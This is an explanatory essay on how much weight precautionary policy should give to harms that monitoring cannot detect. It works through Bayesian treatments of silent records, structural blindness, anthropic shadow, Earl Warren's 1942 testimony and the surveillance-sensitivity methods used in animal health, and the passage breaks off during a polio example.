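# How much weight precautionary policy should give to harms that monitoring cannot detect

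## What a silent record and a precautionary measure are

Regulators of medicines, chemicals and consumer products monitor for harm after a product reaches the market by collecting reports from doctors, companies and users and by commissioning studies. A silent record occurs when a product is widely used and somebody has grounds to suspect that it causes a particular injury, but the regulator's files contain no case of that injury. The regulator can then leave the product alone, investigate further, or impose a precautionary measure, which is a restriction, condition or duty that takes effect before anyone has established the harm.

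The choice is awkward because a harmful product that is poorly monitored leaves the same silent record as a harmless one. Arguments about how far policy should guard against undetected injuries usually refer to the precautionary principle. The idea goes back to the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a founding principle of German environmental law in the 1970s. By the time of Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), variations on it had appeared in at least fourteen international documents.

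### Four reasons for silence

There may be no harm. That is the explanation everyone hopes for, and often it is the right one.

Monitoring can also miss a harm because it covers too few people. Clinical trials are the standard example. *Using Machine Learning for Pharmacovigilance* (2022) notes that pre-approval drug studies include a few hundred or a few thousand participants, under controlled conditions that may not match ordinary use. A trial of 2,000 people will probably miss an injury that affects one patient in 20,000, even if investigators examine every participant carefully.

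After a drug is approved, enough people usually take it for its harms to be detectable, but cases can still go unrecorded. Much drug monitoring relies on spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients or companies report suspected harms on their own initiative. Germany's professional code obliges doctors to report suspected drug reactions, but *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) cites a survey in which only 43% of general practitioners knew of this duty. *Pharmacovigilance Insights into Ibuprofen's Neuropsychiatric Safety* (2025) gives other reasons people don't report reactions: reporting is a nuisance, the reaction looks minor, or they fear the consequences.

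Larger trials and more diligent doctors would help with both of those problems, but not with structural blindness, in which a monitoring system would record nothing however many cases occurred. One cause is a long delay before the harm appears. *Evaluation of the safety profile of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists* (2026), a study of thyroid cancer reports for a widely used class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, points out that randomised trials cannot reveal such tumours, which emerge only after long use. If a drug causes cancer after ten years, a one-year trial will miss it no matter how many people take part. Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019), in *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*, give a more extreme example. Unintended mutations in an edited embryo might do no apparent damage until the person reaches old age, by which time later generations may carry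 them too.

A monitoring system also misses any outcome that nobody measures. If no one tests the hearing of children whose mothers used a product in pregnancy, mild hearing loss will go unrecorded. This gap is hard to close deliberately because, as Ahteensuu (2022) observes in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle*, nobody can test for an unknown risk or know the exact extent of their own ignorance.

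The last cause is an outcome too common to stand out. Suppose a drug triggers some heart attacks among people of an age when heart attacks are frequent. Each doctor sees an ordinary heart attack and has no reason to report it. Detecting the excess would require comparing the rate among users with the rate among similar non-users. Voluntary reports do not allow that comparison because they do not show how many people took the drug, so nobody can calculate a true rate from them. *Signal Detection of Depression and Suicidality Associated with Finasteride and Dutasteride* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own data.

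Whether monitoring can detect a harm depends on both the system and the harm. The thyroid cancer study used Europe's database of spontaneous reports because those reports cover years of use that no trial covers. A regulator who learns that one source cannot detect a harm therefore does not yet know whether other sources can.

### Probabilities and errors

The prior probability is the probability a regulator gives to a claim, such as "this product causes this injury", before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior probability is the one the regulator gives it afterwards. Here the evidence is the silent record. How much it should change the regulator's probability depends largely on the detection probability, which is the chance that someone recognises and records a given case of the harm and is zero in a structurally blind system.

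The base rate is the true frequency of the harm among the people exposed, whether or not it is recorded. It is easy to confuse with the reported rate. Five reports from a million users give the exact reported rate, but they are weak evidence of the base rate without an estimate of how many cases went unrecorded.

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a precautionary measure against a harm that turns out not to exist. A missed harm is a real harm that nobody took timely measures against. Statisticians call the parallel mistakes in drawing conclusions type I and type II errors. As Ahteensuu applies these terms to risk, a type I error is wrongly concluding that a technology is unsafe, and a type II error is wrongly concluding that it will do no severe damage.

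Scientists conventionally guard more against type I errors than type II errors, because a false finding, once accepted, misleads the work that builds on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a school of thought that would reverse this preference for regulators, because believing a dangerous substance to be safe can be disastrous. With a fixed body of data, a regulator who acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer harms but raise more false alarms, and reducing both kinds of error requires better data.

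### Weak and strong precaution

Two texts are the standard examples of the precautionary principle, and their requirements differ. One of them, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), is the usual example of weak precaution. It applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Where such threats exist, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective action to protect the environment.

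The usual example of strong precaution is a statement drawn up by 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (Science and Environmental Health Network, 1998) calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It also places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent "rather than the public". The statement does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, and it does not mention cost-effectiveness.

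Under the Rio wording, a company cannot block a cheap and useful restriction merely by pointing out that nobody has proved the harm, but the regulator still needs a positive reason to restrict. Ahteensuu stresses that the Rio text rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay but does not make it a justification for acting. The text also does not tell the regulator to ignore a silent record. It disqualifies the argument that there is no proof of harm, but not the argument that a search which would have found the harm found none.

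Under the Wingspread wording, the regulator should act once there is a threat, and the company has to produce the evidence. A silent record helps the company only if it can show that the monitoring would have caught the injuries. Supporters see placing this burden on the company as the main attraction. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may do better by not looking for harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this worry from the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends strong precaution partly because it requires firms to research the risks of what they sell.

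Critics say the weak version is empty and the strong version is impossible to follow. Sunstein calls weak precaution a truism, but a useful one. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until people were sure it was a problem. Koplin and colleagues similarly reply that uncertainty delayed action on lead, asbestos and cigarette smoke. So even if the weak version is philosophically trivial, it rules out an argument that people keep making.

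The objections to strong precaution have more force. Sunstein argues that if any possible risk triggers the principle, it forbids every option, because regulation also creates risks. Banning a medicine, for example, harms the patients it would have helped. Defenders answer that most formulations concern severe dangers and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The Wingspread signatories also asked for an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action". This answer rebuts the charge that precaution is incoherent, but it doesn't give regulators a method for comparing the alternatives. Completely reversing the burden of proof fails for a different reason. As Ahteensuu explains, nobody can show that an activity has no harmful consequences of any kind. Regulators can therefore ask an activity's proponents to show safety only up to some standard, and where the design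 of the monitoring prevents it from detecting a harm, most of the argument will be about that standard.

Ahteensuu finds that writers use the labels "weak" and "strong" for at least four separate contrasts: how much evidence a measure requires, who carries the burden of proof, whether precaution is permitted or obligatory, and whether costs count. A measure can be weak on one of these and strong on another. The European Union's public summary of the principle, quoted in Ekman's *Precautionary principle*, advises against carrying out a possibly harmful policy while scientists still disagree, which is close to strong precaution. The European Commission's guidance of 2000, however, attaches conditions such as proportionality and an examination of costs.

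Measures differ in severity too. Sunstein reports a scheme by the lawyer Richard Stewart that ranges from allowing regulation under uncertainty, through safety margins and a duty to use the best available technology, to prohibition. For weak precaution, Sunstein himself suggests matching the response to the evidence, with research for a faint suspicion, public disclosure for a firmer one, and controls for one firmer still. Asking a regulator whether to take precautions is therefore of little use without naming a measure.

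### Three meanings of weight

When a policymaker promises to give undetected harm more weight, the promise could refer to three different things.

The weight given to a harm could refer to its probability. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic predictions more weight than optimistic ones (*A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks*, 2025). *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* (2021) discusses Martin Peterson's position, which treats precaution as a rule about what decision makers should believe and includes a preference for false positives. The standing objection is that a regulator who systematically discounts reassuring evidence will end up with a distorted picture of the world. *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment* (Juzaszek, 2025) responds that high stakes can change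 how much evidence a lawmaking body needs before it may believe in a danger, without themselves counting as evidence. This position seems easier to defend, because a 10% probability stays at 10% and the argument is about whether 10% is enough to believe in the danger.

Weight could also mean a multiplier on losses, where the regulator leaves the probability unchanged but counts each unit of harm as worse than an equal unit of cost or forgone benefit. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has working figures for this. One of its divisions starts from a rule that HSE put to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, under which a safety measure may cost up to three times its benefit when workers bear the risk. For the public, the factor is two at low risk and ten at high risk. HSE treats these figures as rules of thumb and did not derive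 them from a formula. The philosophical case for a multiplier often rests on the idea that doing harm is worse than failing to do good. Koplin and colleagues point out that philosophers dispute this idea, and that accepting it would still not settle how large the multiplier should be.

Finally, weight could mean a rule about who must prove what, as in the Wingspread statement. Koplin and colleagues see such rules as a way of getting decision makers to put more weight on avoiding certain outcomes. A policy can combine a burden of proof with a multiplier. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains the British duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The presumption is that an employer will adopt a safety measure unless the employer can show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

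Distinguishing these meanings at least helps avoid counting the same worry twice. A regulator who inflates the probability of an unseen injury, triples the loss assigned to it, and then requires the company to disprove it has made the decision stricter three times, possibly while intending to do so only once.

### A hypothetical product

An invented product lets these distinctions be tried out on numbers. Suppose the following:

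- 300,000 people use the product for one year.
- Before looking at that year's record, the regulator gives a 10% prior probability to the claim that the product injures 1 user in 10,000 a year. The remaining 90% goes to the claim that it never causes this injury.
- If injuries do occur, 6% of them reach the regulator as reports, a figure that comes from research on how many drug reactions doctors report.
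- Nothing else gives rise to reports of this kind, so a single one would show that the product is to blame.

The year ends and no report has arrived. In the terms defined above, the base rate if the product is harmful is 1 in 10,000, the detection probability is 6%, and the underreporting rate, the share of cases that never reach the reporting system, is 94%.

This example is simpler than a real case, in which a regulator would have to consider many possible base rates, would be unsure of the 6%, and would usually face an injury with several causes. The monitoring here is poor, but it can detect the harm, since each injury has some chance of producing a report. Ahteensuu argues that the mere possibility of harm cannot justify precaution, because almost any imagined threat would then justify a ban. I therefore assume that the 10% prior rests on something definite, such as a related product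 that has caused the same injury.

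## Deciding whether silence is evidence of safety

Whether the silent year is evidence that the hypothetical product is safe depends on the monitoring system. With some systems, the maker would be right to cite the 300,000 people who used it without a reported injury, but with others a critic would be right to reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

### The saying and the Bayesian reply

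Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, used the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" in 2002 about the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it against people who concluded from the lack of evidence for intelligent life on other planets that there was none. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives some counterexamples. The lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited lately. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes infers from a dog's failure to bark that the dog knew the culprit.

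Philosophers call this kind of reasoning the argument from ignorance, and since John Locke they have usually classed it as a fallacy. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare the textbook example, that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't, with the claim that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The strength of each argument depends on how likely the missing evidence was to turn up. The drug argument can be a good one, because a toxic drug tends to produce effects that a proper test would find. The ghost argument fails because nobody expects to see a proof that ghosts don't exist, even if there are none.

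The strength of silence as evidence also depends on how complete the record is, which Hahn and colleagues call its epistemic closure. If a timetable does not list Hatfield as a stop, the train almost certainly doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. When the organiser of a staff picnic reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming", this is strong evidence that he is coming if everyone has answered the invitation, but very weak evidence if nobody has. A file of spontaneous reports is much more like the organiser's inbox than the timetable, because people may not have reported the harms that occurred.

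People seem to reason this way without training. In one experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University rated how convincing various arguments were, from 0 to 10. Arguments for a negative conclusion scored slightly lower than arguments for a positive one (4.27 against 4.53). The reliability of the source mattered much more: arguments from good sources averaged 5.58, and those from poor sources averaged 3.21.

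Stephens shows that absence of evidence is evidence of absence under three conditions:

- The person judging is not already certain that the thing exists.
- The evidence would be more likely to appear if the thing existed than if it did not.
- The judgement takes account of everything else the person knows, including anything that would have stopped the evidence from appearing.

The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence still holds if "evidence" means proof, since finding no harm never rules it out. It also holds where nobody has looked for harm. Stephens gives the example of a drug whose side effects nobody has tried to find, where the lack of evidence is not even slight evidence of safety.

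Sometimes a company says there is no evidence of harm while its opponents say there is no evidence of safety, and often both are referring to the same lack of data. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that failing to find a good argument for a claim can lower its probability. They assume that the claim is more probable the more good arguments for it exist, and that a search is more likely to find one if there are many. But they warn that counting the missing arguments for a claim while ignoring the missing arguments against it usually leaves out relevant evidence.

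Evidence that a product is safe consists largely of searches that would probably have found a harm and didn't. If nobody has made such a search, there is no evidence of either harm or safety, and the estimated probability of harm should not change.

### How much silence should change the probability

Write H for the claim that the product causes the injury and S for a silent record. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability:

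P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / [P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H)]

The upright bar means "given", so P(S | H) is the probability of a silent record if the product is harmful. The formula is easier to use as odds, meaning the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of H after silence = odds of H before × P(S | H) / P(S | not H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the harm exists divided by its probability if the harm does not. When the evidence is silence, a ratio of 1 leaves the odds of harm unchanged, and a ratio of 0.5 halves them.

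A year ends either in silence or with at least one report, so P(S | H), the probability of silence if the product is harmful, is 1 minus the probability of a report if it is harmful. The same holds for a harmless product. The likelihood ratio, P(S | H) / P(S | not H), is therefore below 1 exactly when harm makes a report more likely. The critic's saying is correct for a structurally blind system, because harm doesn't make a report more likely there. If a system has any real chance of recording the harm, silence lowers the probability of harm, although the reduction may be tiny.

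A regulator can use the same algebra to check their reasoning. The prior probability of harm must equal the average of the posteriors after a report and after silence, weighted by how likely each outcome was. So if a report would have raised the regulator's suspicion, silence must lower it, and a regulator who would become more worried in either case is being inconsistent.

### The hypothetical product after a silent year

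If the product is harmful, it should injure about 1 in 10,000 of its 300,000 users, or 30 people. With 6% of injuries reported, that gives 1.8 expected reports. Each user has a 6-in-a-million chance of being injured and having the injury reported, so the chance of no reports at all is 0.999994^300,000, or about 0.165. If the product is harmless, there will certainly be no reports, because only injuries from the product produce them. The likelihood ratio for silence, harmful versus harmless, is therefore 0.165.

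The prior probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 0.165 gives 0.0184, which is a posterior probability of 1.8%. (It is a coincidence that the number of expected reports is also 1.8.)

Silence from a system that misses 94% of injuries can still be fairly strong evidence of safety if enough people use the product. With only 30,000 users, the regulator would expect 0.18 reports from a harmful product and would receive none 84% of the time. The posterior probability of harm would then be 8.5%, hardly lower than the prior. The strength of the evidence depends on surveillance sensitivity, the chance that the whole system records at least one case if the harm is present at the stated level. Sensitivity is 83.5% in the earlier example with more users, but the regulator would have to estimate it for a real product.

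Dropping the assumption that nothing else causes reports does not weaken the evidence from silence, as long as the other causes work in the same way whether or not the product is harmful. Suppose that unrelated illnesses produce an average of one report a year in both cases. The probability of silence is then 0.368 if the product is harmless and 0.061 if it is harmful, so the ratio is still 0.165. The unrelated illnesses do weaken the evidence that a report provides, because they could have caused it.

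A more serious worry is that the system may not work as described. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is structurally blind to this injury, perhaps because doctors have no diagnosis for it. If the product is harmful, silence can now come about through blindness, or through a working system that happens to record nothing:

P(S | H) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.165 = 0.332

The posterior rises from 1.8% to 3.6%. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) describes the general form of this calculation, which statisticians call a zero-inflated Poisson model. The paper's example is burglary counts compiled from insurance claims. Some neighbourhoods have a count of zero because nobody broke in, and others because the residents could not afford insurance.

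Now suppose that the silence continues, with another 300,000 users each year.

| Silent years | Probability of harm if the system certainly works | Probability of harm with a 20% chance of blindness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 2.2% |
| Without end | approaches 0 | approaches 2.2% |

In the right-hand column, the probability of harm never falls below about 2.2%. After many silent years, the regulator can dismiss the possibility that the product is harmful and the system works. But the silence is no evidence against the possibility that the product is harmful and the system is blind, because a blind system would have stayed silent throughout. The minimum is therefore 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 2.2%.

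Most of the fall in the probability of harm comes in the first year, and by the third, waiting longer barely lowers it. Only evidence about the monitoring itself, or from a different kind of monitoring, can take the probability below the floor. Whether 2.2% is low enough to leave the product alone depends on the action threshold, the probability of harm above which acting is better than not acting.

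The weak point is the 20% probability that the system cannot detect the harm, which in practice is often a judgement. At 5% the floor would be 0.6%, and at 50% it would be 5.3%. Silence cannot correct a bad estimate, because a year without reports raises the overall probability only from 20% to 21%. The most likely explanation for the silence is still a harmless product.

A 20% chance that the system cannot detect the injury in any user also differs from a certainty that it misses 20% of users. If it certainly missed 20%, the regulator would expect 1.44 reports instead of 1.8, and the posterior after one year without reports would be 2.6%. Further silence would push the posterior towards zero, provided that the system had no other blind spots and the injury was no more common among the missing users than among the rest. If the injury occurred only among the missing users, the system could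 not detect it at all. The burglary figures may have a similar gap, because households without insurance tend to be poorer and may also lack alarms, which could make them more likely to be burgled.

### Several monitors with one blind spot

When monitoring is doubtful, adding a second system helps more if the two don't fail for the same reason. Suppose a second system monitors a different 300,000 users and also detects no harm. If each system has an independent 20% chance of being blind to the harm, the probability that both would be silent about a harmful product is 0.332 squared, or 0.11, and the posterior probability that the product is harmful is 1.2%. If whatever blinds one system also blinds the other, the second adds only as much evidence as another year of the first, and the posterior is 2.4%.

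The gap widens quickly as the regulator adds systems. Ten silent systems with separate blind spots would reduce the probability of harm to about two in a million, while ten with a shared blind spot would leave it at 2.2%. In the hearing-loss example from the previous section, doctors' reports, insurance claims and school health records are separate files, but they share a blind spot because all of them will be empty if nobody tests the children's hearing. Before counting silent sources, a regulator should therefore ask whether they depend on the same test, diagnosis or group of people.

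### Catastrophes that leave no observers

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes an extreme blind spot. People can find traces only of past catastrophes that left survivors or allowed observers to evolve later. The paper argues that historical records therefore make extinction risks look smaller than they are.

The simplest model in "Anthropic Shadow" (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) assumes that a catastrophe had probability P of happening in some past period, and that humanity had probability Q of surviving it. Given that humanity exists, the probability that the catastrophe happened is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is about 9%, which understates the true 50% by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, that factor grows without limit. "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that the historical record deserves no confidence as a guide to events that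 nobody could survive.

In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle collider experiments were safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, so its survival is not evidence that the experiments are safe.

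Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, disputes the claim that survivors must adjust their estimate of catastrophe risk for the fact that they survived, using an example in which nobody dies. The example is a planet where each catastrophe may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. Inhabitants who still see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But a blue sky is also more likely if catastrophes are rare, so it is evidence of a low rate. The two effects cancel exactly, so the inhabitants can count past catastrophes and ignore the colour of the sky. Crisford argues that the same is true of survival.

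Survival can be evidence of low risk, although a defender of the anthropic shadow can object that nobody could have observed the alternative. Crisford tests this objection with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival carried no information, the player would have no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000.

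This seems decisive for anyone who wants probabilities to guide action. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas defends in more detail the same conclusion, that the evidence from survival offsets the supposed bias in the record.

In *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, Taylor (2023) supposes that the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of ending in extinction, and that the two were equally likely beforehand. Survival was 90 times more probable under the lower risk, so having survived reduces the probability that the risk was 99% from 50% to 1.1%. Taylor gets this result under both of the leading theories of how to reason from one's own existence. Crisford found a way to preserve the anthropic shadow, but it requires a very large number of inhabited planets, and observers who compare themselves only with others at the same point in their planet's history.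 Crisford considers the second requirement arbitrary.

If these replies are right, Hut and Rees's argument regains much of its force, because 4.5 billion years is a long test. But surviving a short period, such as the history of a new technology, is still almost no evidence against a small risk. If we start with a 10% probability that we live in a world with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of extinction, surviving one year lowers that probability only to 9.99%, because such a world has a 99.9% chance of surviving any given year.

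Evidence from beyond the Earth can help whichever side is right. Ćirković and colleagues accept that astronomers can estimate the risk of a collision with a black hole by studying the Sun's neighbourhood, without inferring it from the Earth's survival. Such evidence needs checking too. Tegmark and Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, use the ages of planets, including the Earth's relatively late formation, to put an upper limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that the Earth's formation date reveals nothing about that rate.

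### Earl Warren's ominous sign

Some people treat silence as a sign of danger. On 21 February 1942, Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, testified to a congressional committee about the threat of sabotage by Japanese Americans. There had been no sabotage in the state since the war began. Warren (1942), in *National Defense Migration*, called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". The lack of sabotage convinced him, more than perhaps any other factor, that the enemy had timed it for later. The committee's chairman agreed that saboteurs "would be fools to tip their hands now". Warren supported removing Japanese Americans from military areas, and the government later interned them.

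Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, takes the case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes and identifies the error. A fifth column, a secret group working for the enemy, might well hold back, but an absence of sabotage is even more likely if there is no fifth column. Suppose a fifth column had a 90% chance of waiting, and that without one there would certainly be no sabotage. Silence would then reduce the probability of a fifth column from 10% to 9.1%. Warren could fairly have said that the quiet proved very little, but he had no grounds for saying that it made the danger more probable. Since he would surely have counted sabotage as evidence of a fifth column, he had to count its absence as evidence against one.

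Warren's position is partly right, because silence can make a waiting fifth column more likely. A reader commenting on a later rerun of Yudkowsky's essay separates three possibilities: an active fifth column, a waiting one, and none. If their prior probabilities are 5%, 5% and 90%, and an active one would certainly have struck by now, silence rules out the active one and raises the probability of a waiting one to 5.3%. But it also raises the probability of none to 94.7%, so the total probability of a fifth column falls from 10% to 5.3%.

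The same thing happens with the hypothetical product. As years pass with no harm detected, the probability that it is harmful in a way monitoring cannot detect rises from 2% to 2.2%, while the overall probability that it is harmful falls from 10%. Someone who looks only at the probability of undetectable harm will see it rise, and may not notice that the probability that the product is safe has risen more.

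Warren also mentioned other evidence, including the timing of the attack on Pearl Harbor and the invasions of France, Denmark and Norway. If those precedents were relevant, they justified a higher starting probability that a fifth column was waiting, but the silence added nothing to them. Warren also told the committee that the enemy had "unquestionably" planned such activities for California. That violates Stephens's first condition, because no observation can change the mind of someone who is already certain.

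Warren's testimony may also show a shared blind spot. He had asked roughly 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about subversion or disloyalty. None had received any, which he found "almost unbelievable". But state and local officers had been told to leave such investigations to the FBI, so their answers did not amount to 80 independent searches. Warren also did not consider that residents might have had nothing to report.

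### When silence should raise suspicion

Concealment alone does not make silence evidence of harm. In one of Stephens's examples, a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, so unmarked snow is no evidence for or against bears. If a company would certainly destroy every report of injury, silence likewise leaves the probability of harm at 10%. If there is a 50% chance that it would do so, and the system otherwise works as first described, silence lowers the probability to 6.1%. Stronger suspicion of the company cannot raise the probability above 10%, because a harmless product would also have produced no reports.

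Silence raises the probability of harm only if it is more likely with a harmful product than with a harmless one. That is possible only if a harmless product would normally generate some reports. Suppose that unrelated illnesses lead to an average of two reports a year. A harmless product then has a silent year 13.5% of the time. Suppose also that a company that knows its product is harmful has a 20% chance of suppressing all reports, while the maker of a harmless product never suppresses any. The likelihood ratio is now 1.6, so a silent year raises the probability of harm from 10% to 15%.

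Warren would have needed an argument of this form, showing both that California should have expected some sabotage from malcontents unconnected to a fifth column and that a fifth column was holding those malcontents back as well as its own members, but he showed neither.

A regulator that suddenly stops receiving reports of harm should also consider mundane explanations, such as a broken online form. Such a fault is equally likely whether the product is harmful or harmless, so the more likely the fault is, the closer the likelihood ratio comes to 1 and the weaker the silence is as evidence of safety. Sending a few test reports would show whether the system still works.

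## Measuring how likely the monitoring was to notice the harm

The calculations for the hypothetical product assumed a 6% detection probability. When monitoring of a real product has found no harm, the regulator has to estimate that probability and defend the estimate, probably against a company that wants it higher and critics who want it lower. Animal health authorities have the most practice at this. A country that wants to export cattle must persuade its trading partners that its herds are free of certain diseases, using mostly negative results as evidence.

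The standard method, from Martin, Cameron and Greiner's *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (2007), estimates surveillance sensitivity from a description of the monitoring. It has spread slowly beyond farming. One Health EJP's *Combined report for all subtasks within the development of output-based metrics* (2022) found 147 articles on surveillance standards defined by what the system can achieve, and only six of them concerned public health.

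### Choosing a level of harm to look for

An authority could rule out even one infected animal only by testing every animal with a perfect test. Authorities therefore choose a design prevalence, the lowest level of infection that the system must be able to detect, and "free" means "below the design prevalence". European law reflects this limit for classical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats. According to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, a 2013 regulation replaced the status of "free" country with one of "negligible risk".

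The calculated chance that monitoring will detect a disease depends on the prevalence assumed, called the design prevalence. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)* covers 109 Swedish deer farms and assumes that three are infected. If 5% of the deer on an infected farm have the disease, the monitoring has a 43.4% chance of finding it. If only 1% have it, the chance is 12.8%. A lower design prevalence requires more surveillance, but an outbreak caught at that level is easier to control, as *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country* points out.

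*Freedom from Infection* (Stresman, Cameron and Drakeley, 2017) proposes setting the design prevalence for malaria at a level too low to sustain transmission, so that any infection the system misses will probably die out. Product injuries have no such level, because a product that injures one user in a million will keep doing so for as long as people use it. The regulator therefore has to decide how much harm would be worth finding.

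In the running example, the design prevalence is 1 injury per 10,000 users, and a year with 300,000 users gives a surveillance sensitivity of 83.5%. At a design prevalence of 1 per 100,000, the sensitivity would be only 16.5%. A company could cite the first figure and a critic the second without either making an arithmetic error.

### From a case to a record

The next step is to draw a scenario tree, a diagram of everything that has to happen between an infection and a confirmed record. Each step gets a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Groups with different risks or different chances of detection get separate branches. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance that a case on that branch is confirmed and recorded.

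Cameron, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, work through foot-and-mouth disease in North African cattle:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The animal shows detectable signs | 95% |
| The farmer or herder notices them | 95% |
| The farmer or herder calls a vet | 70% |
| The vet suspects the disease and sends a sample | 100% |
| The laboratory tests the sample | 100% |
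| The test is positive | 99% |
| All six | 62.5% |

Getting 90% of farmers to call a vet would raise the overall probability of detection to 80%, while a perfect laboratory test would add less than one percentage point. Farmers may not call because they fear the consequences or mistrust the authorities, and a vet whose client would suffer from a report has a conflict of interest. The probabilities are rough estimates based on the general impressions of vets from Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia at a 2019 workshop, and the two that the table sets at 100% look especially optimistic.

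The hypothetical product's 6% detection probability could come from a similar tree. Suppose that 60% of injured users see a doctor, 25% of those doctors suspect the product, half of those who suspect it send a report, and the regulator recognises the injury in 80% of the reports. Multiplying these gives 6%. If a warning letter led twice as many doctors to suspect the product, the detection probability would double to 12%, and one silent year would then lower the probability of harm from 10% to 0.3% instead of 1.8%. If no doctor ever suspected the product, the detection probability would be zero however good the other steps were, and the system would be structurally blind.

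The chance of detecting one case then has to be scaled up to the population:

surveillance sensitivity = 1 − (1 − design prevalence × detection probability)^n

Here n is the number of people or animals that the system covers. For the product, the formula gives the 83.5% above.

Coverage can matter more than accuracy. In another of Cameron and colleagues' examples, inspectors test birds from 100 of 233,770 poultry barns every week for avian influenza. The survey has a 95% chance of detecting the disease in an infected barn that it samples, but the authority wants to find the first infected barn within five days, and the chance of that is about 0.03%.

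### Combining several kinds of monitoring

Most systems have several components, such as farmers' reports, slaughterhouse inspections and blood surveys. If they work independently, the system misses the disease only when every component misses it, so the combined sensitivity is:

S = 1 − (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂) × (1 − S₃)

Let p be the prior probability that the disease is present at the design prevalence. After a silent period, Bayes' theorem gives:

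probability of freedom = (1 − p) / (1 − p × S)

The formula assumes that a disease-free country never records a case. That is reasonable for animal diseases, because officials retest every positive result until they have confirmed or dismissed it.

Suppose the probability of disease, p, is 5% and three components have sensitivities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that all three miss the disease is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.28, so the combined sensitivity is 0.72. A year with no detections then lowers the probability of disease from 5% to 1.5%.

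Now suppose that all three depend on the same vet. The slaughterhouse inspectors look for the disease, and the laboratory tests blood for it, only if this vet suspects it. If the disease is present, there is a 50% chance that the vet suspects it, and if so, the farm visits always confirm a case. The other two components can detect the disease only when the farm visits have already detected it, so they add nothing to the combined sensitivity, which is 0.5. The posterior is 2.6%.

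Each component has the same sensitivity as before, so assessing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. In an intermediate case, where the vet had an 80% chance of suspecting the disease and the components otherwise worked independently, the combined sensitivity would be 0.66 and the posterior 1.8%. Martin and colleagues' method includes adjustments for dependence, but analysts can only adjust for a shared step they have noticed.

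### Polio in Australia

*An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) applied the method to people. Countries look for poliovirus by testing stool samples from children who develop sudden limp paralysis, although most infections cause no symptoms. Australia recorded no wild polio between 1977 and 2007, and the model measured how much the country's monitoring in 2000–2005 added to confidence that the virus was absent.

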